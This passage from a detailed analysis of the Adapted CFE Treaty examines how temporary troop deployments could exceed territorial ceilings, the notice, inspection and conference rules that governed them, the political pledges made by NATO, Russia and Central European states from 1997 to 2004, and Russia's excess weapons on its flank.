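If the exceptional amount had been limited to a list of qualifying events, an aggressor could have stayed just short of them. If all thirty members had been required to approve it, an aggressor among them could have vetoed its victim's reinforcements. But without either rule, the only legal difference between the basic and exceptional amounts, for a country allowed to use both, was that the exceptional amount led to an emergency meeting.

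### Several hosts at once

A temporary deployment could exceed a territorial ceiling, but not the deploying country's national ceiling. If the United States moved 459 tanks from Germany to Poland, the American total in Europe stayed the same, and Germany had room for 459 more under its territorial ceiling. If the tanks came from the United States, the American total in the treaty area rose and had to stay within the national ceiling of 1,812. The exception therefore allowed armies to gather in one place, which the treaty was meant to control.

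National ceilings were not a tight constraint, at least for NATO as a whole. The Arms Control Association (1999) compared the national ceilings that NATO's nineteen members had proposed with what they held on 1 January 1999, and the agreement signed that November kept the same totals for the three ground categories:

- 19,096 tanks allowed and 16,540 held
- 31,787 ACVs allowed and 25,185 held
- 19,529 artillery pieces allowed and 16,403 held

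NATO could therefore have added 2,556 tanks in Europe before its members reached their limits. The United States alone could have more than doubled its holdings. Boese's *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* lists 3,465 U.S. weapons of all five kinds in the treaty area, against a new limit of 7,582.

Each host also had its own allowance, and nothing in the agreement stopped neighbours from using theirs at the same time. The tank ceilings of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary totalled 4,000. If all four had hosted exceptional deployments at once, they could have taken in another 1,836 tanks, 2,892 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces, raising their combined tank limit to 5,836. Slovakia joined NATO only in 2004, but it was already a candidate in 1999 and would have been free to host allied forces even without membership.

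The maximum was not realistic. The entire American entitlement of 1,812 tanks would have fallen 24 short of it, so other allies would have had to send armour as well, which would have raised political and transport difficulties. Four simultaneous basic deployments were more plausible. They would have added 612 tanks to the region, more than an exceptional deployment could add to any one country. Since each host stayed within the basic amount, none would have needed exceptional circumstances or triggered an emergency conference. The Russian parliament objected to simultaneous use because of this gap between country limits and regional totals.

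By Lachowski's count, the same four countries had promised to lower their ceilings by a total of 1,700 ground weapons. Their exceptional allowances totalled 6,408.

The rules were no stricter for Russia's allies, so Belarus could have hosted 459 Russian tanks above its ceiling of 1,800. Russia often needed no exception within its own borders, because its subceiling covered only the flank regions. Kaliningrad, an exclave bordering Poland, had no subceiling, so Russia could legally have moved thousands of tanks there from the rest of the country. Its only commitment not to do so was a political promise of restraint.

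### Other routes past a ceiling

A government that wanted more weapons on its soil could also seek a higher ceiling through the ordinary procedure, which required another country to lower its ceiling by the same amount. In any five-year period, a country could raise its tank ceiling by up to 20 percent, capped at 150 tanks, and any member could block a larger increase by objecting within 60 days. Twenty percent of Poland's ceiling was 346 tanks, so the cap applied, while Slovakia could have added 95. The basic temporary allowance gave Poland 153 tanks without any other country having to lower its ceiling. Lachowski calls the revision procedure cumbersome and presents temporary deployments as the more expedient alternative.

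Lachowski's diagram of the limits places temporary deployments on top of the permitted increase in a ceiling, which suggests that a state could use both. On that reading, Poland could in theory have raised its ceiling of 1,730 tanks by 150 and hosted a temporary deployment of 459 more, for a total of 2,339. At Istanbul, however, Poland promised not to raise its ceiling in the foreseeable circumstances, which ruled out the increase of 150 for as long as it kept that promise.

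Weapons in transit didn't count against the territorial ceilings of the countries they crossed if they left each country within 21 days and spent no more than 42 days in transit in total. The 21-day limit also applied to crossing a region with a subceiling. An American brigade that landed in Germany on its way to Poland would have had 21 days to cross Germany, and its tanks would have counted under the Polish ceiling on arrival. If Poland had no room under its ceiling, the brigade needed one of the allowances in Article VII. Transit to a place outside the treaty area had no numerical limit, so a force of any size could have crossed Hungary on its way to Bosnia, which was not a member. Forces that passed through the whole area within seven days didn't count even against their owner's national ceiling. Any member that doubted whether a force was really in transit could ask about it in the Joint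 Consultative Group, and the governments involved had seven days to respond.

Peace operations had the widest exemption. Tanks, ACVs and artillery in a country for an operation under a UN Security Council or OSCE decision didn't count against its territorial ceiling, in any number, for as long as the mandate allowed. They still counted against their owners' national ceilings. A mandate from NATO or the Commonwealth of Independent States, the Russian-led association of former Soviet republics, would not have been enough. Russia and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the OSCE decides by consensus, so neither side could have used this exemption against the other's wishes.

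Armoured personnel carriers belonging to internal security forces did not count toward the ceilings, and those forces' infantry fighting vehicles counted only above a threshold. The threshold was the number held in November 1990, 5 percent of the country's ACV ceiling or 100 vehicles, whichever was greatest, so Russia's was at least 564. The exemption mattered on Russia's flank, where temporary ACV deployments were not allowed, because interior troops could bring their personnel carriers into the North Caucasus without using any of the army's quota. Members had to make sure that these forces didn't acquire more combat power than internal security required, but the agreement did not quantify that limit.

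Finally, a deployment could stop exceeding a ceiling without any foreign tanks leaving, if room opened up under the ceiling. Suppose that Poland had 1,730 tanks, the most its ceiling allowed, and hosted 153 American ones as a basic deployment. If the Polish army then scrapped 153 of its own tanks, the total would fall back to 1,730. The two-monthly updates would stop, and the ceilings would not prevent the American tanks from staying for as long as Poland agreed to have them.

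## Notices, inspections and the emergency conference

A temporary deployment had no fixed end date, so the other members' main protection was knowing about it. The host and the sending country had to report the weapons above the ceiling and let inspectors count them. If the excess went beyond the basic amount, they also had to explain it to all the members at a conference. These rules, which are slightly inconsistent in places, are in Articles VII and XXI of the adapted treaty and in its protocols on information exchange and inspection.

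### Two sets of reports

Governments would have known roughly what weapons were in each country even when nobody was over a ceiling. In the OSCE's text of the agreement, each member had to report four times a year how many tanks, ACVs and artillery pieces it had in each country. Every host had to report all the weapons on its soil, including foreign ones. Between these reports, a change of 30 tanks, 30 ACVs or 10 artillery pieces required a new notice within five working days. A host that let an ally use some of its headroom also had to announce the amount, start date and duration. American tanks in Poland would have appeared in both the American and the Polish figures, so any other member could have compared the two.

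When a ceiling was about to be exceeded, the duties depended on what the host called the activity. For an exercise, the host and the participants had to give 42 days' notice. The host had to report the exercise's purpose, participants and area coordinates, and the dates on which the total would go over the ceiling and come back under it. The participants had to name their units and the bases they came from.

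The first notice of a temporary deployment was due only on the day the weapons exceeded the ceiling. The host had to give the purpose, estimated duration, countries involved, area and number of weapons above the ceiling. The sender's first notice needed only the number and the area. Within 21 days, both had to give exact coordinates, and the sender had to add the purpose, expected duration and units involved. Both then had to send updates every 90 days. They had to report any further increase of at least 30 tanks, 30 ACVs or 10 artillery pieces within five days, while smaller increases could wait for the next update.

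The shorter notice for deployments is reasonable, since a country that fears an attack can't wait 42 days for help. But the host and the sender decided whether to call a movement a deployment, and therefore how much warning their neighbours got. This gave governments a strong reason to use the label when they wanted to move a brigade across a border quickly.

The states involved also had to send the Joint Consultative Group an explanatory report within the same 21 days for a deployment, and then every two months until the excess ended. The treaty doesn't specify what the report had to contain, so a host could probably have met the requirement with a few paragraphs and repeated much of the text in later reports.

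These notices covered most of what the US Senate had wanted states to declare in 1997. But the duration was only an estimate, and the host could revise it in every update. Poland could have written "six months" in March and "another six months" in September without breaking any rule on notices.

The host's notices also served as evidence of its consent. A summary of the agreement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy presents this as an answer to a key security concern of Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan. If Russia had reported a deployment in one of these countries and the host had sent no notice, the other members would have seen at once that something was wrong. The system was weaker against private pressure, because a notice shows that a government agreed but not how freely.

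When a state exceeded its own territorial subceiling, it sent all the notices itself. If Russia had moved 100 extra tanks into the North Caucasus, for example, no host government would have sent separate figures to compare with the Russian ones.

### Inspections that the host could not refuse

NATO's *Report on Options for Confidence and Security Building Measures (CSBMs), Verification, Non-Proliferation* (2000) counts more than 3,000 inspections under the original treaty by December 2000. Most were at sites the host state had declared, and each state had to accept a yearly quota of these. A state could also ask to inspect an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse.

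For an excess over a ceiling, the adapted agreement added a third type, the inspection within a "designated area", which the host could not refuse. It could only delay one for force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond its control, and then it had to explain the reasons in writing and estimate the length of the delay. These inspections came on top of the ordinary quota, and the days on which the host first had to accept them were:

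| Reason for the excess | First | Second | Third | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, if over the ceiling for more than 21 days | Day 7 | Day 60 | Day 150 | Every 90 days |
| Basic temporary deployment | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Every 90 days |
| Exceptional temporary deployment | Day 27 | Day 75 | Day 180 | Every 90 days |

(An exercise owed the second and later inspections only if it passed 42 days and became a deployment.)

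An exceptional deployment could be three times the size of a basic one, yet its first inspection came only three days earlier than a basic deployment's, and its second fifteen days earlier. From day 180 the two schedules were identical. A short deployment could avoid these inspections altogether. If 459 extra tanks arrived in Poland and left after 25 days, the other members would have had no right to inspect them under these rules, though some might have seen them on an ordinary visit.

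The host, whose ceiling was exceeded, and the sender could not join the inspection team. Neither could any other country with treaty-limited equipment on the host's territory, even if that equipment had nothing to do with the deployment. All other members could join, so 28 countries, including Russia and Belarus, could have helped inspect an American deployment in Poland. A team could have up to 20 inspectors, with no more than nine from any one country. If 20 places were too few for all the countries that wanted to join, the team could instead have five inspectors from the lead country and one from each of the others, or 32 people in the Polish example. The interested countries had to agree among themselves who would lead.

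The inspectors chose the area, which could be as large as 10,000 square kilometres, or about 150 times the limit for an ordinary challenge inspection. At least a quarter of it had to overlap with the area that the host had notified. The rest could lie outside, which was sensible because a host that wanted to hide extra tanks was unlikely to put them in the area it had reported.

The team had 72 hours to search the area and could split into four groups. In an area of the full size, each group then had 2,500 square kilometres to cover. The host had to provide vehicles and, where possible, a helicopter for up to seven hours of flying. On arrival the inspectors received a map and a briefing with three totals: weapons already recorded in the country in the annual data, other weapons that fitted under the ceiling, and weapons above it. The host had to explain any difference between the last total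 and its notices.

Inspectors could look inside any building where the limited weapons were normally present. The escorts could cover sensitive equipment and keep the team out of sensitive places, but had to say whether any limited weapons were inside and, if so, show or declare them. They could also refuse entry to buildings whose only doors were two metres wide or less, too narrow for a tank.

The inspecting states paid for travel to the border, and the host paid for the rest, including food, lodging and transport. Poland, for example, would have had to feed and transport Russian officers inspecting American tanks. This cost was small compared with that of moving a brigade across Europe, so it probably wouldn't have persuaded anyone to end a deployment early.

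A larger problem was that the right to a designated-area inspection arose only in response to a notice that a ceiling had been exceeded. If a government exceeded a ceiling without reporting it, a suspicious neighbour had to rely on the older methods. Of these, only challenge inspections reached undeclared places, and the host could refuse them. The rules were therefore strictest for governments that admitted an excess, although quarterly figures, annual data or other countries' satellites could still expose an unreported one.

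### A conference with nothing to decide

When a deployment exceeded the basic amount, the Netherlands, as depositary, had to call a conference of all the members within seven days of the notice. The conference could last up to 48 hours, or longer if everyone agreed. The host and the sender had to "explain the nature of the circumstances" that had led to the deployment. The chairman of the Joint Consultative Group would inform two OSCE bodies in Vienna, the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, so countries outside the treaty would also hear about it.

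Article XXI doesn't provide for a vote at this conference or let the participants refuse a deployment, shorten it or declare that the circumstances weren't exceptional. The sender didn't have to pause the deployment while the conference met, and its tanks could have stayed even if every other member had rejected the explanation given by the host and the sender.

The meeting could still have been useful. A country that expected an attack could have used it to show thirty governments the evidence of its neighbour's mobilisation, with the neighbour in the room. A country with a weak excuse would have had to give it in front of every government whose opinion mattered. Whether this would have restrained any government depends on how much it cared about being embarrassed, and this was never tested.

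A member that wanted more than 48 hours could also demand an extraordinary conference, which had to open within 15 days and could last three weeks. It could do the same for a basic deployment if it considered that exceptional circumstances had arisen. The members at that conference would have considered the circumstances and their effect on the treaty, but the article doesn't give them the power to end a deployment either.

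### One exceptional deployment, date by date

Suppose the agreement had been in force and Poland's own weapons filled its ceilings. On 1 March the United States sends 400 tanks, 600 ACVs and 300 artillery pieces, all above the basic amounts and within the exceptional ones. Another 40 tanks follow on 10 April. Counting 1 March as day 1, and assuming that everyone uses the full time allowed, the calendar would have been:

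| Date | What had to happen, or could happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Poland and the United States notify all members. |
| 8 March | Last day for the conference to open. |
| 10 March | Last day for countries to say that they want to join the first inspection. |
| 13 March | Last day for those countries to consult on the team and its leader. |
| 22 March | Coordinates, unit details and the explanatory report are due. |
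| 25 March | The lead country announces the inspection, at least 36 hours before the team arrives. |
| 27 March | The first inspection can begin. |
| 15 April | Notices of the 40 extra tanks are due. |
| 14 May | The second inspection can begin. |
| 22 May | First two-monthly update of the explanatory report. |
| 20 June | First 90-day update of the notices. |
| 27 August | The third inspection can begin. |
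| 25 November | The fourth inspection can begin, with another every 90 days. |

The protocol doesn't specify the day from which the 90-day updates run. In the table, they run from the fuller notice of 22 March. If they ran from 1 March, the first would be due earlier, on 30 May.

The conference comes very early. By 8 March the members would have had Poland's stated purpose, its estimate of the duration and the two countries' own totals. They might not have had the coordinates, the unit names or the written explanation, which weren't due for another two weeks, and inspectors couldn't have counted anything for another 19 days. If Russia had suspected that there were 600 American tanks in Poland instead of 400, it would have had to rely on its own intelligence to make the case.

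Holding the conference before the inspectors reported can be defended, because members need to talk quickly in a crisis and waiting for the findings would have delayed the meeting until about a month after the tanks arrived. But the agreement doesn't automatically provide for a second meeting once the findings are in, though one would expect it to. The members could have discussed the findings in the Joint Consultative Group, or one of them could have asked for an extraordinary conference. The public might not have learned of the findings at all, because nobody could publish them without the consent of the country that led the inspection.

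The demands also didn't grow as the deployment got older. Poland would have had to accept up to five inspections in the first year, the fifth from 23 February, and up to four in the second. The paperwork would have been the same in the fifth year as in the second, with no new conference. If the negotiators had wanted the procedure to push forces out over time, they could have required a new conference every six months, for example, or more frequent inspections after the first year. The schedule they chose gives everyone a decent count of the tanks but puts little pressure on the host to send them away.

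### "And" in one article, "or" in another

Two articles of the treaty differ on when the depositary must call the conference. Article VII requires one when a deployment exceeds a ceiling by more than 153 tanks, 241 ACVs "and" 140 artillery pieces. Article XXI, which sets out how the conference works, lists the same three numbers but joins them with "or".

The difference could matter a great deal if a deployment put Poland over its ceilings by 459 tanks, 723 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces, which is the maximum exceptional amount in the first two categories and the basic amount in the third. Article XXI would require the Netherlands to call a conference, but a literal reading of Article VII would not, because the artillery excess isn't above 140. NATO could have accepted that limit on artillery fairly easily, since aircraft can do much of the same work and had no territorial ceilings.

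The negotiators almost certainly meant "or". A deployment had to stay within all three numbers to count as basic, so exceeding any one of them made it exceptional. The protocol on information exchange also uses "or" where it requires the host to send a notice that the excess has passed the basic amount, and that notice was presumably meant to set the conference in motion. The next paragraph of Article VII also uses "or" when it lets any member ask for a conference because an exercise and a deployment together exceed the basic amount. If "and" were right, an exercise and a deployment that together had 200 extra tanks could lead to a conference, but a single deployment of 400 tanks might not.

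Someone probably carried the "and" over from the sentence that sets the basic limit, where it is correct. A government in a hurry could still have pointed to the literal wording of Article VII, and the Netherlands would have had to choose between the two readings. The Joint Consultative Group was supposed to resolve such ambiguities, but any single member could have blocked agreement. The choice would probably only have delayed the objectors, because one of them could have requested an extraordinary conference and waited 15 days instead of seven.

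The drafters were no more careful with the inspection rules. The rules for basic deployments apply to an excess "at or below" the same three numbers, joined by "or", and those for exceptional deployments apply to an excess above them, also joined by "or". A force with 400 extra tanks and 100 extra guns fits both descriptions, so under a literal reading Poland could have claimed the slower schedule, which would have delayed the first inspection by three days. The same wording appears in the exemption from inspection, where it could have done more damage.

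### The exemption for forces already in place

Some basic deployments escaped designated-area inspections completely. The exemption applied if every weapon in the deployment was properly declared at its actual temporary location, on another state's territory, in two sets of data. One was the first information exchange after the agreement entered into force, due 30 days later. The other was every annual exchange after that, due each 15 December. (If the agreement entered into force in the 60 days after a 15 December, that December's exchange counted as the first.)

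The first condition was the most restrictive. If the agreement had entered into force on 1 June, the first exchange would have been due on 1 July, with figures for 1 June. Tanks that arrived on 2 June couldn't have been in it, so a new deployment could never qualify, even if the host declared it carefully. In effect, the rule gave a privilege to foreign forces that were already in place when the agreement began, and it could last as long as they stayed and both countries kept declaring them.

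For these forces, the host and the sender didn't have to send the fuller notices after 21 days or the updates every 90 days. Several duties remained:

- They still had to notify the excess on the first day, and any increase of 30 tanks, 30 ACVs or 10 artillery pieces.
- The weapons still appeared in the quarterly and annual figures, and inspectors could visit declared sites under the ordinary quota, which covered 20 percent of a state's units and depots each year.
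- The explanatory report and its two-monthly updates seem to have survived too, because they come from Article VII and the exemption covers only the notices in the protocol. But the deadline for the first report was tied to the 21-day notice, which these deployments didn't have to send. A government that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that the duty had gone with it.

The exemption has some logic. If the annual data already show 100 tanks at a base, a team of 20 inspectors searching 10,000 square kilometres every 90 days won't learn much. The special inspections were designed for forces that had just arrived and whose exact location was uncertain.

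The deployments hardest to call temporary received the lightest scrutiny. A garrison that was there before the agreement began, and that its owner declared at the same place year after year, looks a lot like a permanent base, yet it would have had fewer inspections than a brigade that arrived for six months. The loose "or" makes this worse, because a force of 459 extra tanks and 100 extra guns is "at or below" the artillery number, so its owner could have claimed the exemption for the whole force. No sensible reading allows this, but better wording would have ruled it out.

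The text names no country, so it doesn't show for whom the negotiators wrote the exemption. Russian equipment in Georgia fits the conditions well, because it was already there and Georgia agreed at Istanbul to a basic temporary deployment at two bases. NATO's long-standing foreign forces fit much less well, since they were mostly in Germany and other western countries with room under their ceilings. Moldova had given up temporary deployments altogether. Georgia is therefore the most likely candidate, but this is an inference from the wording and the circumstances, and it is still unclear whether the negotiators had Georgia in mind.

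Even there, the exemption would have mattered only if Georgian and Russian weapons together exceeded Georgia's ceilings of 220 tanks, 220 ACVs or 285 artillery pieces. Otherwise there would have been no excess to inspect, and the Russian tanks would have fallen within Georgia's unused allowance.

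## Political promises that restricted use of the allowances

The adapted agreement set no end date for a temporary deployment and gave the emergency conference no power to stop one. Between 1997 and 1999, NATO, Russia and several Central European states tried to fill part of this gap with promises outside the treaty articles, most of them conditional. In 2004 the Russian parliament listed what it would treat as a breach.

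### "Substantial combat forces"

In its best-known promise, NATO said that in "the current and foreseeable security environment" it would rely on interoperability, integration and the ability to reinforce its members rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, made this promise unilaterally in a statement on 14 March 1997. NATO repeated it in Section IV of the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security*, which it signed with Russia in Paris on 27 May.

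The wording of that pledge leaves NATO some flexibility. "Additional" exempts the forces already in place, "permanent" exempts temporary ones, and the opening phrase lets NATO reconsider if Europe becomes more dangerous. The Founding Act doesn't define "substantial", and governments have argued over its meaning since NATO began sending units to its eastern members. The pledge also doesn't specify a territory, whereas NATO's pledge on nuclear weapons, in the same section, covers only the new members. Lachowski describes the conventional pledge as covering them too, and they were certainly Moscow's concern, but read literally it would also apply to an extra American division permanently based in Germany.

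Alongside the promise, NATO kept the right to reinforce. It said that it would need adequate infrastructure and that reinforcements might come to defend against a threat of aggression, to support peace missions, or for exercises consistent with the adapted treaty. Russia promised to show "similar restraint" in Europe but did not specify a number or area.

The pledge mainly restricted permanent stationing that the adapted agreement would have allowed. If Poland had consented and had enough room under its ceiling, an American armoured brigade could lawfully have moved there permanently. The pledge didn't limit how many tanks could come temporarily, but it gave some political importance to whether a deployment was really temporary. A brigade that stayed above Poland's ceiling for ten years might have complied with Article VII while breaking the pledge.

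### NATO's statement of December 1998

By 1998 Russia wanted to know how NATO would use the exceptions NATO was requesting. On 8 December the secretary general, Javier Solana, said the allies were willing to renounce additional permanent stationing of the weapons limited by the treaty, "provided that we have flexibility in emergency situations" (NATO 1998).

*The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, which Dunay and Zellner wrote shortly before the Istanbul summit, describes the argument inside NATO that led up to this. The United States, with support from Britain and Spain, wanted as much military freedom as possible. Germany thought this would undo the stability it hoped to get from territorial ceilings. The proposal NATO tabled on 22 June 1998 largely followed the American view and already contained the figures of 153 and 459 tanks.

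Dunay and Zellner report that in July 1998 a Russian admiral calculated that NATO could add 1,799 tanks, 4,142 ACVs and 2,142 artillery pieces in Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary if it used its headroom, raised the ceilings and sent the largest temporary deployments. They also report that in October Russia said it could accept twice the basic amount, or 306 tanks, if headroom was used, and might discuss the exceptional amount under certain conditions. The Arms Control Association still reported Russian opposition to the exceptional category that winter, so the offer was probably tentative.

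Germany then tried to have exceptional deployments counted from the weapons a host actually held, not from its ceiling. If Poland had 1,500 tanks at home, the German method would have allowed a total of at most 1,959 on its soil, compared with 2,189 under NATO's proposal. The United States and some smaller allies refused because they feared the method would limit reinforcements. Germany had to settle for a declaration of restraint, which Dunay and Zellner call "entirely non-binding".

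That declaration is NATO's *Statement On CFE* (1998), which the sixteen allies issued together with the three countries about to join. Besides the assurances that exceptional deployments would not be routine or a cover for permanent bases, it contains several more specific undertakings:

- NATO would use up any headroom before exceeding a ceiling.
- The size and make-up of a crisis deployment would fit the crisis.
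- The allies would "seek to prevent any potentially threatening broader or concurrent build-up".
- The pledge on permanent stationing covered air forces as well as ground forces, though not headquarters or support units.

The undertaking on headroom added very little to the treaty as signed, because a country exceeds its ceiling only after its headroom is used up. NATO went slightly further by saying it did not expect to need deployments in any country larger than the exceptional amount. In the Polish example, the allies could lawfully have brought 689 tanks but expected to bring no more than 459. This came close to what Germany had wanted, but it was only a forecast, and NATO reserved the right in the same sentence to use both allowances in full.

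The undertaking on concurrent build-ups dealt with a case the treaty left open, in which several neighbours host deployments at once. But the undertaking was only to "seek to prevent" such build-ups, and NATO itself would have judged which were "potentially threatening". Dunay and Zellner note that the undertaking did not change the American view that all countries should be able to host exceptional deployments at the same time.

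The inclusion of aircraft was a real addition, because the treaty had no territorial ceilings for them.

### Lower ceilings with the exceptions intact

The Central European states made their promises in annexes to the Final Act, which is in OSCE's *Istanbul Document 1999* (1999). Four of them promised to lower their territorial ceilings. The table sets these promises against the ceilings they signed at Istanbul:

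| Country | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery | Total cut | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 957 to 795 | 1,367 to 1,252 | 767 to 657 | 387 | End of 2002 |
| Hungary | 835 to 710 | 1,700 to 1,560 | 840 to 750 | 355 | End of 2002 |
| Poland | 1,730 to 1,577 | 2,150 to 1,780 | 1,610 to 1,370 | 763 | End of 2003 |
| Slovakia | 478 to 323 | 683 to 643 | 383 (no cut) | 195 | End of 2003 |

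The cuts came largely out of the allowance for weapons in monitored storage. The new Czech ceiling of 795 tanks, for example, was still 41 above the country's existing limit for active units. Slovakia's new tank ceiling, however, was 53 below its limit for active units.

Poland's tank ceiling fell by exactly 153, so one basic temporary deployment would have restored the old maximum. The match may be a coincidence, though it would have made the cut easy to explain in Warsaw.

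In its statement, each of the four expressly kept its right to the full exceptional amount. According to Dunay and Zellner, Germany had tried to persuade Poland to limit its exceptional deployments voluntarily, but the United States objected and preferred lower ceilings.

The statements also differ on what the extra tanks would be added to. The Czech and Hungarian governments reserved 459 tanks "in excess of the country's territorial ceiling". The Polish government wrote only that it "may host on its territory up to" 459 while its ceiling was coming down. Dunay and Zellner report that Russia wanted the three new NATO members to count exceptional deployments from their actual holdings until the agreement entered into force. Only the Polish wording allows that reading, which would have meant a maximum of 2,036 tanks once Poland's holdings had fallen to 1,577.

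Belarus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine also promised not to raise their ceilings through the treaty's general procedure. They limited this promise to "current and foreseeable" circumstances and expected similar restraint from others. Poland's promise depended specifically on Russia's existing force levels in Kaliningrad and on Belarus keeping its ceilings where they were. Poland had been reluctant to lower its ceilings, and agreed only after Belarus dropped a planned 20 percent increase and Russia gave an assurance about Kaliningrad and Pskov. Germany's participation helped NATO's new members politically, because it meant they were not the only members accepting such a restriction.

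Dunay and Zellner estimate that the cuts and the promises not to raise ceilings offset "a good half" of the flexibility that NATO had proposed. That estimate looks a little high for the four Central European states. They could have raised their ceilings by 1,807 ground weapons in a five-year period and hosted another 6,408 in exceptional deployments, or 8,215 in all. They gave up the 1,807 and cut 1,700, which together equal about 43 percent of that total. Dunay and Zellner may have counted differently, and the promise not to raise ceilings would have offset more over several five-year periods.

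The Czech and Hungarian cuts were to take effect only after a "successful and satisfactory" end to the adaptation process, and Poland's depended on restraint by its neighbours. When the deadlines passed, the adapted agreement was not in force, so there were no territorial ceilings to lower. Only Poland had made a separate promise about the weapons it owned.

### Russia's promise on Kaliningrad and Pskov

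In its annex, Russia promised "due restraint" in the levels and deployment of ground weapons in "the region which includes" Kaliningrad, which lies between Poland and Lithuania, and Pskov, which borders Estonia and Latvia. It added that, in the situation at the time, it had no reasons, plans or intentions to station substantial additional combat forces there permanently, on the ground or in the air. If necessary, it would rely on reinforcement, including temporary deployments, in a manner compatible with the treaty.

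Russia's wording is close to NATO's, and it also leaves "substantial" undefined and exempts temporary deployments. The promise is weaker than a freeze on Russian weapons in the area, and Russia didn't define the region's outer boundary.

Russia's reservation gave it far more room to reinforce its territory than the Central European states had. Pskov, like Kaliningrad, had no territorial subceiling, because the 1996 Flank Document had taken it out of the flank. Russia could therefore reinforce either place from within the country without using the allowances in Article VII. If Russia had sent 1,000 tanks to Kaliningrad and called the move temporary, it would not have triggered the special notices, designated-area inspections or conference. Poland would have had to rely on Russia's ordinary data, ordinary inspections and its own intelligence.

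NATO could have temporarily deployed at most 459 tanks above Poland's ceiling, while Russia faced no such cap on moving tanks into Kaliningrad. Polish negotiators therefore had good reason to tie their own restraint to what Russia did there.

### The Duma's conditions of 2004

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, attached a list of threatening circumstances to the December 2004 ratification. According to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database, Russia could respond to any of them with political and diplomatic steps and, where necessary, measures "affecting the regime" of the treaty.

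Many of the circumstances on the Duma's list concern political promises. One is a failure to keep to NATO's statement of December 1998, or to Annexes 1 to 4 and 7 to 11 of the Final Act, which come from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Germany, all NATO members by the end of 2004. The Duma left out the matching promises by Belarus and Ukraine not to raise their ceilings, as well as Russia's own promise on Kaliningrad and Pskov. Another circumstance is a failure to fulfil Section IV of the Founding Act.

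The clause on "simultaneous or subsequent use" of temporary deployments went further than NATO's promises. NATO had promised to try to avoid concurrent build-ups, but had said much less about one deployment following another. Its assurance about frequency covered only exceptional deployments. A series of basic deployments in Poland would have been consistent with it, as long as NATO didn't intend them as permanent stationing, but the Duma could have counted the series as a threat.

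The Duma's clause doesn't specify how many hosts or tanks would be too many, or how long the gap between deployments should be. The only test is whether use of the allowances fits the agreement's goals, and Russia would have judged that itself. The Duma could reasonably reply that NATO had reserved just as much discretion with the phrase "potentially threatening". But that phrase was part of a promise of restraint, while the Duma used its clause to justify abandoning obligations.

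The Duma also expected that treaty members that had joined alliances since 1999 "will assume commitments" to reduce their territorial ceilings and not raise them again. This referred to Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia, which had joined NATO that March, although Slovakia had already made such a promise. The Duma also expected states joining the treaty for the first time to accept additional limits on their forces, on changes to those limits and on "temporarily exceeding them". The obvious candidates were Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

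Russia had failed in 1999 to get Poland or any other state to accept a cut in the exceptional amount, and its parliament was now asking newcomers for one. A parliamentary statement could not oblige the Baltic states to agree, but Russia would have had leverage because the Duma wanted the terms of accession settled in the Joint Consultative Group, where one member could block a decision. The agreement never entered into force, so the Baltic states never had to negotiate over the cut.

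### What a government could do about a broken promise

None of these promises was legally binding, whereas the treaty's ceilings would have been. Disarmament Diplomacy's *NATO and Russia Agree Accord* (1997) reported that the Founding Act needed no approval from parliaments because it was not legally binding. NATO and Russia also stated in the Act that neither had a veto over the other's actions. In the Final Act, Poland "commits herself politically", and Slovakia and Belarus also called their commitments political. The thirty members only "took note" of most of the annexes.

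The promises arguably still had some legal weight. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an instrument that one party makes when a treaty is concluded can help to interpret the treaty if the other parties accept it as related. Had the adapted agreement entered into force, Russia could have cited NATO's 1998 statement as evidence that "temporary" excluded a permanent base. NATO could have answered that taking note of a statement is not the same as accepting it. Even if Russia had won that argument, there would still have been no deadline for ending a temporary deployment.

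A government that thought another had broken a promise could raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group or, if the promise was in the Founding Act, in the NATO-Russia consultative council. The treaty's members also intended to review the promises at a conference in May 2001. A government could also respond by withdrawing its own promise. For example, if Russia had permanently moved several hundred tanks into Kaliningrad, Poland could have withdrawn its promise not to raise its ceiling.

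The treaty itself gave both sides stronger leverage, and they used it. NATO's members withheld ratification over Georgia and Moldova. A Duma statement made Russia's observance of its political commitments, including those on military restraint in certain regions, conditional on the other parties keeping theirs. The Duma counted the Final Act's undertaking to ratify quickly among those commitments. No NATO country had ratified, so Russia could claim to be free of its promise on Kaliningrad from the day it deposited the statement.

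Russia's position was hard to defend in principle because it dismissed its own promises on Georgia and Moldova as only political, while its parliament treated NATO's political promises as grounds for measures against the treaty. NATO was more consistent in linking political promises to the treaty, but by delaying ratification it also kept the Central European cuts from taking effect. Lachowski (2009), in *The CFE Treaty One Year After Its Suspension*, blames Russia for ignoring its political commitments and the United States for using the treaty as a pawn in its wider dealings with Moscow.

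The Founding Act has outlasted the ceilings it was supposed to accompany. Lozo (2026) writes in *Russia's history myths unmasked* that it might officially still be in effect.

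## Russia's excess weapons in the North Caucasus, 1999-2002

When Russia signed the adapted agreement in November 1999, it had about 1,400 more armoured combat vehicles on its flank than the agreement would have allowed. It was fighting its second war in Chechnya, and it told the other parties that the excess was temporary. Russia first claimed to be within the 1999 limits at the end of 2001, and NATO accepted the claim in July 2002. Russia reported its holdings several times in between, so we can compare its conduct with the agreement.

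### The excess before the war

Russia had already broken the flank limits during the first Chechen war, which began in December 1994. The treaty then allowed it 1,300 tanks, 1,380 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces across its original flank area. By the spring of 1996 it had 1,897 tanks, 4,397 ACVs and 2,422 artillery pieces there, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*. The allies had already eased the terms in September 1995, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It*, and the 1996 Flank Document then gave Russia a smaller flank area and three more years to comply.

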